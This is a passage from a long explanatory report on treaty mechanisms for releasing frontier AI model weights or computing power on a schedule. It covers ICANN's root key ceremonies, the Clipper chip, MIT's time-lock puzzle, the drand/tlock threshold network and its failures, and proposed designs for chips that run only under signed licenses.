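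The American government considered a design that would have divided control of the root key further. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, one of the options on which the Commerce Department invited comments in 2008, shows several root key operators, each holding a share of the root key itself. An operator could keep its share in its own building under its own country's laws, and nobody elsewhere could get it by drilling open a box. In the design ICANN adopted, the foreign custodians hold keys to boxes in a room that belongs to someone else. If a treaty copied ICANN's design, with the encrypted weights and the modules on American soil, foreign custodians would have a good chance of noticing a breach but could not prevent one.

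Detecting misuse is more useful for a root key than it would be for model weights. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), resolvers automatically trust a new root key only if the previous one has signed it and they have checked it for at least 30 days, which gives people time to object. Resolver owners choose which root key to trust, so they could also replace the operator's key with another, though this would be chaotic if they did not all choose the same one. If a model's custodians discovered after 30 days that someone had decrypted the weights, copies would already exist.

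### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993, the Clinton administration announced a chip that would protect telephone calls with strong encryption and still allow wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed it around a secret cipher called Skipjack. Using the chip would be voluntary. AT&T put it into a device that people could attach to their phones.

Every Clipper chip had its own key. The government split that key into two parts, each useless without the other, and gave one to the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other to an office of the Treasury. During a call, the chip also transmitted an access field, a short piece of data containing the key for that call, encrypted under the chip's own key. Investigators who had intercepted the call could obtain both parts by certifying to the two agencies that they had legal authority, such as a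 warrant. They could then combine the parts to recover the key for the call and listen.

Both agencies had to cooperate, so on paper either could have blocked an improper wiretap. But both belonged to the executive branch, as did the FBI, which would have sent many of the requests. The agencies received a certificate that legal authority existed and were not expected to judge the case again. They might well have prevented a corrupt clerk from selling keys, but they would have been much less likely to stop an administration that wanted to misuse the system.

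In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*. He had experimented with a prototype from the same family of hardware and found that users could keep the strong encryption while making the access field useless to the police, and the receiving device would still accept the message. Blaze thought the technique was more practical for stored messages than for live phone calls, but it undermined the scheme's purpose because the people most likely to use it were those the police most wanted to monitor.

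The weakness lay with the person who owned the device and supplied the data, not with the custodians, who had leaked and lost nothing. Even if the two agencies had guarded their parts perfectly and handed them over on request, the investigators would still have recovered nothing. In an escrow of model weights, the incumbent is in the device owner's position, because it supplies the file.

Clipper was already unpopular with privacy groups and much of the computer industry, and foreign customers had no reason to buy a phone whose calls American agencies could decrypt. In July 1994, Vice President Al Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell that the administration was willing to explore other forms of escrow that would use public ciphers and could allow private key-holders. The government remained the chip's main customer, and the program had effectively ended by 1996. The government did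 not withdraw the formal standard until 2015.

### Why a custodian would refuse

ICANN's officers are more independent than Clipper's two agencies were. They work for many employers in many countries, and an officer who refuses to attend an improper ceremony risks little more than a volunteer post, whereas an agency head who refused the Justice Department would have risked a career. But the operator chooses the officers and can bypass them in an emergency, so their independence does more to keep the public informed about what happens to the key than to protect the key itself.

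The two systems differed most in what outsiders could inspect. PTI publishes its procedures and pays an outside accounting firm for a yearly audit. The government kept Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, secret but invited five outside experts to examine it. In their published 1993 report, they found no significant risk that anyone would break Skipjack by a shortcut, and they seem to have been right. But the report was about the cipher, and the flaw Blaze found was in the access mechanism around it. An AI escrow would have to keep the weights secret, but it could let outsiders try to break the rest of the system.

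Neither case is much of a guide to how custodians behave when they have a stake in the outcome. No officer gains if the root zone's signatures expire, since the failures would reach the officer's own country too. Clipper's agencies had nothing to gain from refusing a wiretap. In a treaty escrow, an incumbent that holds a share of the key gains time by refusing to use it on the opening day, and a recipient that holds one gains a model by agreeing to open the escrow too early. ICANN also finds out every three months whether its officers turn up. The states in an escrow might have to act together only once, after five years, unless they rehearsed with a dummy file. Rehearsals would reveal lost shares and broken safes, but not a state's intention to refuse, since that state could cooperate in every rehearsal.

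The shares could go to states that don't care who gets the model. Such a state would have no reason of its own to open the escrow early or to refuse to open it, but it would also have little reason to hold out if the United States or China threatened its trade. It might reasonably decide that an AI treaty between other countries was not worth the loss of trade.

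## Encryption that opens at a date: the MIT puzzle and the drand network

Custodians are vulnerable to threats because they still have a decision to make on the opening day. Time-lock encryption tries to remove that decision. The sender locks a file and hands it over, and after that nobody should be able to read it before the date or keep it shut afterwards. Timothy May raised the idea on an internet mailing list in 1993. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner then worked out two methods in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (1996). The sender can hide the key behind a calculation that takes years, or rely on agents who publish a new key at regular intervals without knowing what anyone has locked with it.

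### A calculation that extra computers can't speed up

The simplest slow calculation is a search for the key. The sender encrypts the file with a key so short that one computer could try every possible key in five years. But a thousand computers, splitting the keys between them, would finish in less than two days, and a lucky guess could open the file on the first day.

Rivest and colleagues wanted a calculation in which every step needs the result of the step before, so that a second computer would have nothing to do. They chose repeated squaring. The maker of the puzzle multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and picks a starting number a. The solver has to square a, keep only the remainder after division by n, square that, and so on, t times in all. Each squaring doubles the exponent, so the result is

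b = a^(2^t) mod n

To lock a key K, the maker publishes K + b (mod n) along with n, a and t. Whoever finds b can subtract it to recover K. The maker sets t by multiplying the desired number of seconds by the number of squarings the solver's computer can do per second.

The maker doesn't have to wait years to find b. Powers of a repeat in a cycle that depends on (p − 1)(q − 1), so anyone who knows p and q can shrink the enormous exponent first:

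e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1)

b = a^e mod n

Suppose that p = 3, q = 59, a = 2 and t = 7, so n = 177. The solver squares 2 seven times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 177 each time, and gets 4, 16, 79, 46, 169, 64 and finally 25. The maker calculates (3 − 1)(59 − 1) = 116 and divides 2⁷ = 128 by it, which leaves a remainder of 12. Then 2¹² = 4,096, and dividing that by 177 also leaves 25. If the key is 100, the maker publishes 100 + 25 = 125.

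The shortcut saves little work with seven squarings, but with trillions it lets the maker finish almost at once, because e is smaller than (p − 1)(q − 1) however large t is. A solver who split n into its factors could take the same shortcut, but nobody knows a practical way to factor n with ordinary computers when p and q are hundreds of digits long. The maker has to erase both primes after making the puzzle, since a thief who found them could solve it immediately.

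### The 35-year puzzle

In April 1999, MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science celebrated its 35th anniversary with a time capsule meant to stay closed for another 35 years. MIT would open it when someone solved a puzzle by Ronald Rivest, so he had to design one that would take that long, according to his slides (Rivest, 2019, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*). Solving it required about 80 trillion squarings.

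In 2013 the survey *Time-lock encryption* found minimal progress on the puzzle and suggested that it might take far more than 35 years, because processor clock speeds had stopped climbing. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved it on 15 April 2019 and revealed a message wishing the laboratory a happy birthday. He used one ordinary desktop processor, an Intel Core i7-6700, and a free software library for large numbers. The computation took three years and three months according to Rivest, or three and a half years according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*.

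A group called Cryptophage finished on 10 May, after two months of computation. It used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a single task, and a faster squaring method by Erdinç Öztürk of Sabancı University. *Time-lock encryption* also gives an estimate of about six days for a chip built only to solve this puzzle. Each speed below is an average, 80 trillion squarings divided by the duration.

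| Solver | Time | Squarings per second |
|---|---|---|
| Rivest's plan in 1999 | 35 years | 72,000 |
| Fabrot's desktop processor | 3 years 3 months | 780,000 |
| Cryptophage's FPGA | 2 months | 15 million |
| Purpose-built chip (estimate) | 6 days | 150 million |

Nobody had found a way to skip squarings. Rivest told MIT CSAIL that the challenge of doing 80 trillion of them "remains unbroken," but that each one required far fewer resources than he had predicted. The puzzle was solved 15 years early because its design fixed the amount of computation, not the time it would take.

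The party with the best hardware therefore opens a puzzle first. If the incumbents set a lock to last five years against the purpose-built chip, Cryptophage's FPGA would need about 50 years to open it, and Fabrot's processor about 1,000. If they set it to last five years on Fabrot's processor, the purpose-built chip would open it in nine days. In 1996 Rivest and colleagues had expected intelligence agencies to be only a small constant factor ahead of consumers. A recipient may well have signed the treaty because it was behind in chips, so a cautious setting would make it wait decades while better-equipped states read the file.

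*Time-lock encryption* describes a way to reduce the guesswork, suggested by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum. Someone would publish puzzles that unlock prize money and see how soon people claimed it. This would give a rough idea of how fast companies and hobbyists can square numbers, but a government with a faster chip would be unlikely to reveal it by claiming a prize.

The delay also begins only when someone starts computing, so a recipient that started two years late would finish about two years late, unless it had bought a faster machine in the meantime. An undetected error in the first year would spoil all the later work, but Shamir found a way to catch errors. The solver multiplies n by a small prime c and works with the remainder after division by the product. Because it knows c, it can use the maker's shortcut to find the correct remainder for c and check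 its work against that at any time. Rivest and colleagues thought puzzles might be best suited to locks of less than a month.

*Time-lock encryption* proposes chains of hashes instead of squarings. A hash function scrambles its input into a short code, and the solver has to scramble each result again, billions of times. This method has no secret shortcut for a thief to steal. The maker has to do all the work too, but can divide it among, for example, 60 computers that each run a separate chain for a month. The end of each chain becomes the key to the start of the next, so the solver has to go through them in order, which takes 60 months at the same speed. A solver with faster hardware would still finish early.

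Despite these faults, a puzzle has no blocking coalition, because a recipient who has the file can open it with only their own computers and electricity, without any custodian's cooperation. MIT has kept using the method. Rivest's 2019 replacement puzzle should take at least 15 years to solve, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*.

### A public clock made of signatures

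Rivest and colleagues preferred trusted agents when timing had to be precise. In one version of their design, each agent would publish a list of public keys for future dates and release the matching private keys as the dates arrived. A list with one key for each day of the next fifty years would take up about 3.6 megabytes. A sender could also split a secret into shares among several agents, so that a set minimum number of shares would be enough to recover it.

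The drand network offers a similar service with a single public key for all future dates. The League of Entropy, a group that includes companies, universities and foundations, runs the network. Its main product is public random numbers. The cryptocurrency network Filecoin, for example, uses them in choosing who adds the next entries to its ledger. In each numbered round, the League's members jointly sign a short message, and the signature serves as the random number because nobody can predict it.

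Drand's quicknet network runs a round every three seconds, according to the settings in *quicknet is live* (2023). The count started on 23 August 2023, so anyone can calculate which round falls at a given time. Five years contain about 52.6 million rounds.

In drand's original design, each round's message included the previous signature, so nobody knew far ahead what the members would sign. Since March 2023 the League has also run networks on which the members sign only the round number. The message for a round in 2031 is already public, but its signature isn't. *tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler) uses that future signature as a decryption key. It builds on identity-based encryption, in which any text, such as an e-mail address, can serve as a public key, and an authority issues the matching private key. In tlock, the round number is the public key and the League is the authority.

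The procedure has five steps:

1. The members jointly create a secret number s. Each gets a share, and nobody ever sees the whole number, so there is no dealer to trust. They publish the public key sG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Multiplying G by s is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to get back from sG to s with ordinary computers.
2. The sender encrypts the file with an ordinary key K, picks a round, and converts the round number into another curve point, H.
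3. The sender chooses a random number r, calculates a mask from sG, H and r, and uses it to hide K. The locked file contains the hidden key and the point rG, but not r itself.
4. When the round arrives, each member multiplies H by its share of s and publishes the result. Any group that reaches the threshold can combine these pieces into the signature sH.
5. Anyone who has the locked file combines sH with rG, obtains the same mask, uncovers K and decrypts the file.

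The two calculations agree because of a pairing, a function e that takes two curve points and multiplies the numbers hidden in them:

e(sG, H)^r = e(G, H)^(rs) = e(rG, sH)

If s is 3 and r is 4, both sides equal e(G, H)¹². The sender raises e(3G, H) to the power of 4. The opener computes the pairing of the point 4G with the signature 3H. Before the round, an outsider has 3G, 4G and H, but no practical way to compute e(G, H)¹² from them.

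Under the scheme *tlock* describes, anyone with a copy of the locked file could read the weights from year five. To prevent this, Gailly and colleagues mention encrypting the contents with one recipient's public key before locking them to the round, so that only that recipient could read them.

The League's members never handle the files, and they do the same work whether one file or a million depend on a round. They can't withhold the key to one file without withholding the keys to all the others locked to that round. If they knew the date of a treaty opening, they could skip that round and continue with the next. A sender could guard against this by also locking the same key to many later rounds. To keep the file locked, the members would then have to stop the network permanently, which would cut off Filecoin and everyone else who uses it.

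### Thirteen operators and the date

Each member's computer signs a round when its own clock reaches the round's date, but the mathematics doesn't prevent early signing. If enough members chose to sign a round for 2031 today, anyone could open every file locked to that round.

Gailly and colleagues reported 23 nodes (computers that each hold a share) and a threshold of 13, so any 13 nodes could open the lock early and any 11 could stop it from opening. No single cloud provider hosted more than 30 percent of the nodes, and the United States, South America, Europe and Asia each had at least one. According to drand's *Timelock Encryption*, quicknet began with 22 nodes run by 18 organizations. If its threshold was 12, the smallest majority, the eight organizations with the most nodes could open every lock early, and the top seven could stop any from opening. These figures date from 2023 or earlier,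 and the League can change them whenever it renews its shares.

drand's *Security Model* states that anyone who collects a threshold of shares can produce every future signature. Members who collude could do this in private, like the six states that meet to decrypt the shared weights, and read every file that anyone had locked on the network. The members probably have little reason to try while people use the network for auctions and bug reports, but a file of frontier model weights would give several governments a reason to approach them.

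An attacker could also interfere with far fewer shares. With 23 nodes and a threshold of 13, someone who ran one node and knocked ten others offline would leave 12 honest nodes, one too few to sign. The attacker could add its own share in private, use the signature before anyone else, and release it late or not at all. drand recommends that nodes accept traffic only from one another to make such attacks harder.

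For eight months, a software error left the threshold with almost no power to stop a rogue member. McClurg (2025) explains in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* that a version released in June 2024 let one operator send commands to the other members' nodes as if their own operators had sent them. A rogue member could have ordered a renewal of the shares, accepted it for everyone, removed the other nodes and lowered the threshold, step by step, until its own nodes could recover the whole secret. A member working on a separate version of the software reported the problem on 18 February 2025, and the developers released a fix the next day.

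McClurg is confident that nobody exploited the error on any major installation, because many people would have noticed the repeated removals. But they would have noticed only during or after the attack, when the attacker might already have the secret. Reviewers had read every changed line, and auditors had checked the new cryptography. The error was in the part of the program that decided which commands to accept, much as Clipper's flaw was in the mechanism around a sound cipher.

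Blocking can be accidental. In February 2024, a drand test network stopped for about 45 minutes. It had started with 12 nodes and a threshold of seven. McClurg (2024) reports in *Post-mortem following testnet outage on 21st of February* that two nodes failed during a renewal of the shares, one operator stopped upgrading and barely answered messages, and a newcomer at another operator overwrote its key by mistake. That left eight nodes, one more than the minimum, and a faulty update then disrupted the connections between them.

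The main network has done much better. Gailly and colleagues reported no interruptions since August 2020, and drand's status page showed 100 percent uptime for the 90 days to 28 February 2026. The network has been more punctual than the root key, and its operators sign every three seconds, so they soon notice when one of them is missing. But the uptime figures cover only the networks the League has decided to keep.

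### Files locked to a retired network

The first public drand network for time-locks, fastnet, started on 1 March 2023. Within a few months, someone checking its signatures with different software found that they didn't match an upcoming technical standard. The signatures were secure, but the mismatch would have made the network awkward for other programmers to use. Romailler (2023) explains in *fastnet is being sunset, long live quicknet* that running the old network beside a new one would have increased the load on the nodes by about 90 percent, while closing it immediately would have cut off its users. The League voted to close it gradually and planned to stop it in December 2023.

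Romailler warned that nobody would be able to decrypt a file locked to a later date, because the members would delete their shares and the signatures would never appear. Anyone can lock a file without telling the League, so it couldn't warn the people affected, and nobody knows how many such files exist, if any. The League later gave users more time, and drand set 31 October 2024 as the deadline for moving to quicknet. On that date, a five-year lock made on fastnet's first day would still have had more than three years left to run.

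While fastnet was winding down, the League also planned to reduce it from 21 nodes with a threshold of 11 to 14 nodes with a threshold of eight. Files due to open before the shutdown would then have needed only eight cooperating nodes to open them, instead of the 11 their senders had counted on.

Volunteers judged that an old service wasn't worth its upkeep, which is normal for software, and no member had to act in bad faith. A recipient in year five might lose a model for the same reason. When a network ends, its members have two bad options. They can publish the secret, which opens every lock at once, or delete it, which leaves every remaining lock shut.

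The operators can also pass the secret to an entirely different group. drand's procedure for renewing shares keeps the public key the same, provided that a threshold of the old members takes part. This would have kept fastnet's locks working if another group had wanted to take over. But the operators in year five may include nobody the recipient trusted at the signing. As in the nine-state scheme, any old shares that departed members kept would remain a risk.

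A treaty could instead set up its own network with drand's free software, let states run the nodes, and forbid them to shut it down before the last opening. There appears to be no published proposal for this. The arithmetic of the nine-state key would apply again, but with one improvement. If a state stopped signing in year two, the others would notice within seconds and could replace it while they still had enough shares. It would be much harder to plan for a state that signed reliably until the last day and then stopped.

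### Blockchains as clocks

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers extend block by block, so its length is a rough measure of time. Gailly and colleagues describe a 2018 proposal to combine Bitcoin's blockchain with witness encryption, in which a sender locks a file to a problem and anyone who has a solution can open it. The solution would be a valid chain that had reached a certain length.

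No committee would hold a key, but the lock would work only if nobody could secretly build a long enough chain before the public chain reached that length, and if somebody made witness encryption secure and practical. The 2018 scheme needs multilinear maps, a mathematical tool that, according to Gailly and colleagues, nobody had yet constructed securely. *Time-lock encryption* calls witness encryption infeasible for now.

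*Time-Lock Encrypted Storage for Blockchains* (Agarwal, Babel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more practical service, in which a blockchain would store an encrypted value and allow decryption only after the chain had reached a chosen height. The service uses threshold identity-based encryption, as tlock does, so the lock again depends on a group of key-holders. Block height also tracks time only approximately. If blocks arrived 10 percent faster than planned, a five-year lock would open more than five months early.

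Such networks could also sign statements other than round numbers. Gailly and colleagues give the example of a lock that opens after a certain round if a fund also contains a certain amount. A treaty might also require that inspectors have certified the recipient's compliance. Someone would then have to report the inspectors' verdict to the network, and that person could block the opening by not reporting it.

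### Copies that nobody can call back

A large quantum computer would break both the squaring puzzle and tlock. It could factor n and use the maker's shortcut, or calculate the League's secret from its public key and produce all future signatures. drand warns against relying on tlock for very long periods and notes that no quantum-resistant version of its kind of encryption is in wide use. The League could switch to a safer method when one exists, but any remaining copies of files locked the old way would stay vulnerable.

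The inner layer of encryption for the recipient could use a quantum-resistant method today, because such methods already exist for ordinary public-key encryption. That would keep thieves out even if they broke the time-lock. The recipient could still use a quantum computer to open the file early, and a state that can negotiate for frontier models might be among the first to have one. Incumbents might accept that risk for a five-year lock, but with a thirty-year lock they would be betting on the progress of a technology they can't forecast, as Rivest did in 1999 with ordinary chips.

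Once the recipient has the encrypted file, the incumbents can't change the opening date, add a condition, or delete copies in another country's vaults. If they came to regret the deal in year three, they could prevent a puzzle from being solved only by stopping the recipient's computers. With drand, they could try to make enough operators stop signing, but that would also block everyone else relying on the network to open a file. The recipient has a practical reason to insist on receiving the encrypted file on the day of signing. If the incumbent kept it in its own building, it could refuse to hand it over even after the League published the key.

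## Chips that need a license to run, and a schedule of growing allowances

Incumbents can hand over a file of weights on the day of signing that stays locked until an agreed date. If they promised computing power instead, they could install chips in the recipient's country that day but limit how much the chips may compute. One way to set the limit is offline licensing, in which a chip needs an operating license like the one CNAS describes but can check it without a network connection. James Petrie, a researcher on AI hardware, has published two designs for this, one for existing chips and one for future ones.

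### Licenses in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the older design, which was meant to be ready within a year. Manufacturers would add it by updating the firmware, the built-in software that a chip loads when it starts. Each license is a small file, signed by a regulator, that identifies one chip and contains a license number and an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last almost eight days at 1.5 billion cycles per second.

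When the chip starts, it looks in its memory for an unused license. It checks that the regulator signed the license, that the license names this chip, and that the license number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the number and adds the license's allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip computes. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another license. If it finds none, it does not compute.

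The record of used licenses has to survive tampering by the chip's owner, who could otherwise reuse one license forever. Petrie suggests eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can burn but not restore. An existing chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. A chip with 100 spare eFuses could accept 100 licenses in its lifetime, or one every 18 days for five years.

The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, and the chip accepts any newer firmware the manufacturer has signed. The manufacturer could therefore write an update that replaces the regulator's key or removes the license check, and a government with power over the manufacturer could order it to do so.

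### Thousands of small locks

An attacker who gets past the single check in the firmware can use the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a newer design that instead spreads thousands of security blocks across the chip. Each block is a small circuit that controls something the chip needs, such as a switch that sends data left or right. The chip produces faulty results even if only some of the blocks stop, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits.

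Every block goes through the same cycle:

1. It generates a random number of 128 bits.
2. The chip's owner sends that number to the licensor.
3. The licensor signs it with a private key. The result is the license.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that is part of its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts the part of the chip it controls.

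A license works only for the number that the licensor signed. A block is extremely unlikely to generate the same number twice, even after trillions of licenses, so old licenses cannot be reused.

The blocks are small. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, and Petrie estimates that the whole block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of them.

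Both designs exist only on paper. Petrie guessed that a proof of concept for the firmware version would take three months, but he did not report one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes embedded off-switches as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. It also cites a CNAS estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread.

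### Raising the allowance by date or by condition

A licensor could use Petrie's off-switch to create a schedule of growing allowances by changing the amount it approves, though Petrie did not propose this. For example, a recipient of 100,000 chips might get enough allowance in the first year to run each chip for 2.4 hours a day, a tenth of full use. The allowance would then rise every year until the chips could run all day in year five. Each increase could happen on a fixed date, or the licensor could wait until inspectors had confirmed that the recipient was keeping its training below the cap.

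*Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, describes a license that specifies a model, a computing budget, a time window and a policy. The chip measures its use and stops at the limit. People decide questions such as whether an agent has caused harm, because the hardware can't. The hardware also can't determine whether a state has kept a treaty, so if an increase in the allowance depends on compliance, someone always has to certify that compliance.

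*Resourced Authority* also includes a hardware maximum that no license can exceed. In an escrow, that maximum would have to be at least as high as the final step of the schedule. If the incumbents set it lower, the chips could never reach full use.

Counting cycles is a crude way to enforce a cap on training. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly an H100's rate in training, 100,000 chips would reach the proposed cap of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. An allowance of 1 percent, or 14 minutes a day, would only extend this to four weeks and would leave the chips almost useless for running models, which the cap allows. Petrie mentions licenses for particular weights or approved workloads, which would fit the bargain better, but he leaves them to future work.

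### Silence shuts the chip

With random numbers, the licensor can't sign licenses in advance, because nobody knows a block's next number until the block generates it. Each renewal therefore requires a new decision, and because the chip won't run without a valid license, a licensor that favors delay can cause it by doing nothing.

Petrie has the chip stop by default because a thief could shield it from every signal, including a command to switch off. To guard against accidents, he suggests licenses that last for days, which would leave time to send the numbers by satellite or carry them on a storage device if the network failed. This helps a recipient whose cable is broken, but not one whose licensor receives the numbers and refuses to sign them.

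Licensing more operations on the first day than the chip could perform in its lifetime would not solve the problem, because a block's allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. The recipient would have to ask for another license after the first power cut.

Ansari describes a less severe design from the research organization RAND, in which a chip without a license falls to 1 percent of its normal performance instead of stopping. The recipient's 100,000 chips would then do the work of 1,000.

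Each license renewal also sends about 10 kilobytes out of the chip, which Petrie acknowledges may worry owners of data centers deliberately cut off from outside networks. Because a chip has to request a license again after every restart, the licensor could also learn how many chips are running and how often they fail.

### Five years of licenses signed in advance

Petrie describes a variant of the block that uses no random numbers, because it is hard to verify that a random number generator works. Instead, the block combines its own ID with a count of the licenses it has used. It keeps the count in antifuses, memory cells that it can write only once, and writes one for every license. He estimates that 2,000 antifuses per block are enough for daily licenses over five years.

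Each block requests its licenses in a predictable order, so the licensor could sign them all on the day the treaty is signed, then time-lock them by date. Nobody appears to have published this combination, and the version below is only an illustration.

A signature of the kind Petrie uses typically takes up 64 bytes. With 1,000 blocks per chip, the licenses would need this much storage:

1,000 blocks × 2,000 licenses × 64 bytes = 128 MB per chip

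128 MB × 100,000 chips = 12.8 TB

All of this would fit on one large hard drive. Producing the 200 billion signatures would take more effort. A machine that made 10,000 signatures per second would need 231 days, and a hundred such machines would need a little over two days.

The licensor would encrypt each day's licenses separately and lock the keys until a network such as drand published that day's round. The recipient would get the whole package at the signing. Every morning it would unlock 6.4 GB of licenses and load them onto the chips. Each license would state the allowance for that day, which would rise from 2.4 hours at the start to 24 in the last year. The chips would not have to send anything out, and the incumbents could not stop them by staying silent.

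The firmware design also has predictable license numbers, and a chip can store several licenses. Petrie treats this as a risk, because owners with a stockpile could keep running their chips after the regulator stopped approving licenses. He suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licenses before they issue more. The recipient of an escrow, however, would want such a stockpile in order to keep running the chips without further approval.

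Petrie's recommendation to mix several kinds of blocks, so that one flaw doesn't unlock a whole chip, complicates the stronger design. Advance signing works only if every block makes predictable requests. If even a tenth of the blocks used random numbers, those blocks would stop without fresh signatures, and the licensor could shut down the chip as before.

The scheme would still have to trust four things:

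- The signer could fill the locked files with worthless data, and the recipient could not read them to check. As a test, the recipient could pick 500 chips at random and have the signer reveal all their licenses immediately. If one chip in a hundred had bad licenses, the sample would include at least one of them with a probability of over 99 percent. This would unlock 0.5 percent of the chips early, and each chip's files would need separate keys. The signer could also keep its private key and make extra licenses for anyone it favored.
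- The clock is outside the chip. If enough of drand's operators signed future rounds early, all the licenses would open at once. If the network closed, as fastnet was due to, the remaining licenses would stay shut and the chips would stop.
- The allowance counter has to count correctly. Antifuses need a high voltage from outside the block, and Petrie warns that an attacker might be able to disable the source. If the count then failed to advance, the block might accept the same license repeatedly.
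- The chips have to arrive and keep working. A license for a chip that the incumbent never shipped is worth nothing.

The time-lock also sets only the earliest day the recipient can use a license. If the chips stayed off for the first year, the recipient would collect 365 licenses of 2.4 hours each. It could then run all 100,000 chips continuously for 36 days, long enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than a hundred times the training cap. To prevent this, each license would also need an expiry date, and each chip would need its own reliable clock.

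### Power cuts and the last license

In both of Petrie's designs, a power cut erases the rest of the current allowance. In the firmware design, the chip can then load the next stored license. Petrie explains that to keep the old allowance, the chip would need memory that only it can rewrite, since an owner could otherwise restore the allowance to an earlier, higher value.

After a power cut, a chip with time-locked daily licenses would have to wait until the next morning. The package contains about 170 more licenses than there are days in five years, and the licensor could release these as spares, but each spare would give the chip extra computing power if no power cut happened. It would be better to split each day's allowance into 24 small licenses that all open in the morning. The chip would then lose one twenty-fourth of the day's allowance in a power cut, and the total allowance would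 not increase. But each block would need 43,800 antifuses instead of 2,000, and each chip would need 2.8 GB of licenses.

After five years, the licenses run out, just when the recipient should have permanent access. A block that has used all its antifuses can't count another license, so it would stop working permanently. Designers of an escrow would have to add a permanent unlock, such as a final license that makes the block burn a fuse and stop checking. Petrie's papers don't include one. Final licenses would also be an attractive target for thieves, because anyone who obtained them early would never need another license.

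### Chips that break or become outdated

Some of the chips will not last five years. If 5 percent failed each year, about 77,000 of the 100,000 would still be running at the end. The licenses for the other 23,000 would not work in replacement chips, because each license identifies a block in the chip that failed. The recipient would have to ask for new chips and new licenses, and the incumbent could delay both.

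The incumbents could instead deliver about 129,000 chips at the signing and reduce the early allowances by 23 percent. The fleet would start with the same total allowance and still have 100,000 working chips in year five, but the incumbents would have to give up more hardware at the start, when they trust the recipient least. If they delivered replacements later, the signer would have to keep its private key for five years, which would give thieves more time to steal it. Destroying the key after the signing would prevent anyone from making extra licenses, including licenses for new chips.

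Even chips that keep working will fall behind. Petrie cites an estimate that the world's stock of Nvidia computing power doubles every ten months. If that continued, the stock would grow about 28-fold in four years. A recipient that started with 1 percent of it would have less than 0.04 percent at the start of year five, when its chips could first run all day. A treaty could instead promise a share of future production, but the recipient would then depend on the incumbents to keep delivering chips.

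Many chips without locks would also be in use at the start. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that AI chips already in circulation will stay in use for a substantial transition period, even if every new chip has to include governance features. CNAS estimates that embedded mechanisms would take five and a half to eight years to become widespread, longer than the five-year bargain. An escrow could begin sooner because it needs only enough new chips for one recipient. But limits on those chips would do little to constrain a recipient that already had a large stock of old ones, so inspectors would have to find and count the old chips too.

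### Licensing as a pause button

Most licensing proposals aim to keep the power to stop chips, which signing licenses in advance would give up. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes offline licensing as a "controllable pause button" for dangerous AI development. A national regulator or a treaty body would set limits on computation and issue the licenses. The issuer might renew them automatically in normal times, but it could refuse when risks rose, when a chip had moved to a prohibited country, or when new export controls applied. The possibility of new export controls should worry a recipient, because a government could deliver the chips, pass a new rule and then shut them down. The paper describes the firmware version as easy to introduce but rates its resistance to tampering as low.

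Using the licenses as a pause button conflicts with using them as escrow. If a regulator can stop the chips when a new model turns out to be dangerous, it can also stop them to preserve its country's lead. If the recipient already has five years of signed licenses, the regulator can't stop the chips for either reason.

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of about ten years that depends less on renewals. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, described it in the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training. Designers could also make these chips run only approved models. The United States and China would both take part and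 would need to register and monitor existing chips in the meantime. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months, an effort that would be hard to hide.

Inference-only chips would suit the first half of the five-year bargain better than a count of cycles, because the recipient could run models all day but couldn't train new ones. They would be less suitable for the second half, because if the restriction is in the circuits, no license can remove it, and a recipient that wanted to train in year five would need new chips from the same few suppliers.

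The proposals are less specific about who would sign the licenses. Petrie leaves the choice open in both papers. In the firmware paper, he argues that chipmakers could distribute licenses but should probably not decide whether to approve them, since they might do so to avoid bad publicity. Several regulators could sign each license, or only a fraction of them, such as two thirds. Domestic regulators or countries in an international agreement could control licensing under the embedded design. *Resourced Authority* calls the signing key "the locus of governance authority" and lists a group of representatives, a regulator or an escrow as possible holders. O'Gara and colleagues consider the choice mainly a matter of policy, but think engineers can help by designing ways for several parties to issue licenses together.

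Ansari considers such shared control speculative, partly because nobody has settled what should happen when one signatory fails to respond. Ansari also expects many states to reject a remote off-switch if one country controls it, even if the technology works. In the November 2026 newspaper column *'Kill switch'*, Sharma finds no widely documented case of a company such as Nvidia, AMD or Intel acknowledging that it remotely disabled commercial chips over an export-control violation.

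The signer may also take orders from someone else. Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues point out in *AI Kill Switches* (2026) that whoever has technical control of a shutdown mechanism may not own or develop the technology, and that some recent American proposals would let government officials order a shutdown. A recipient would therefore need to know which governments could give the signer orders.

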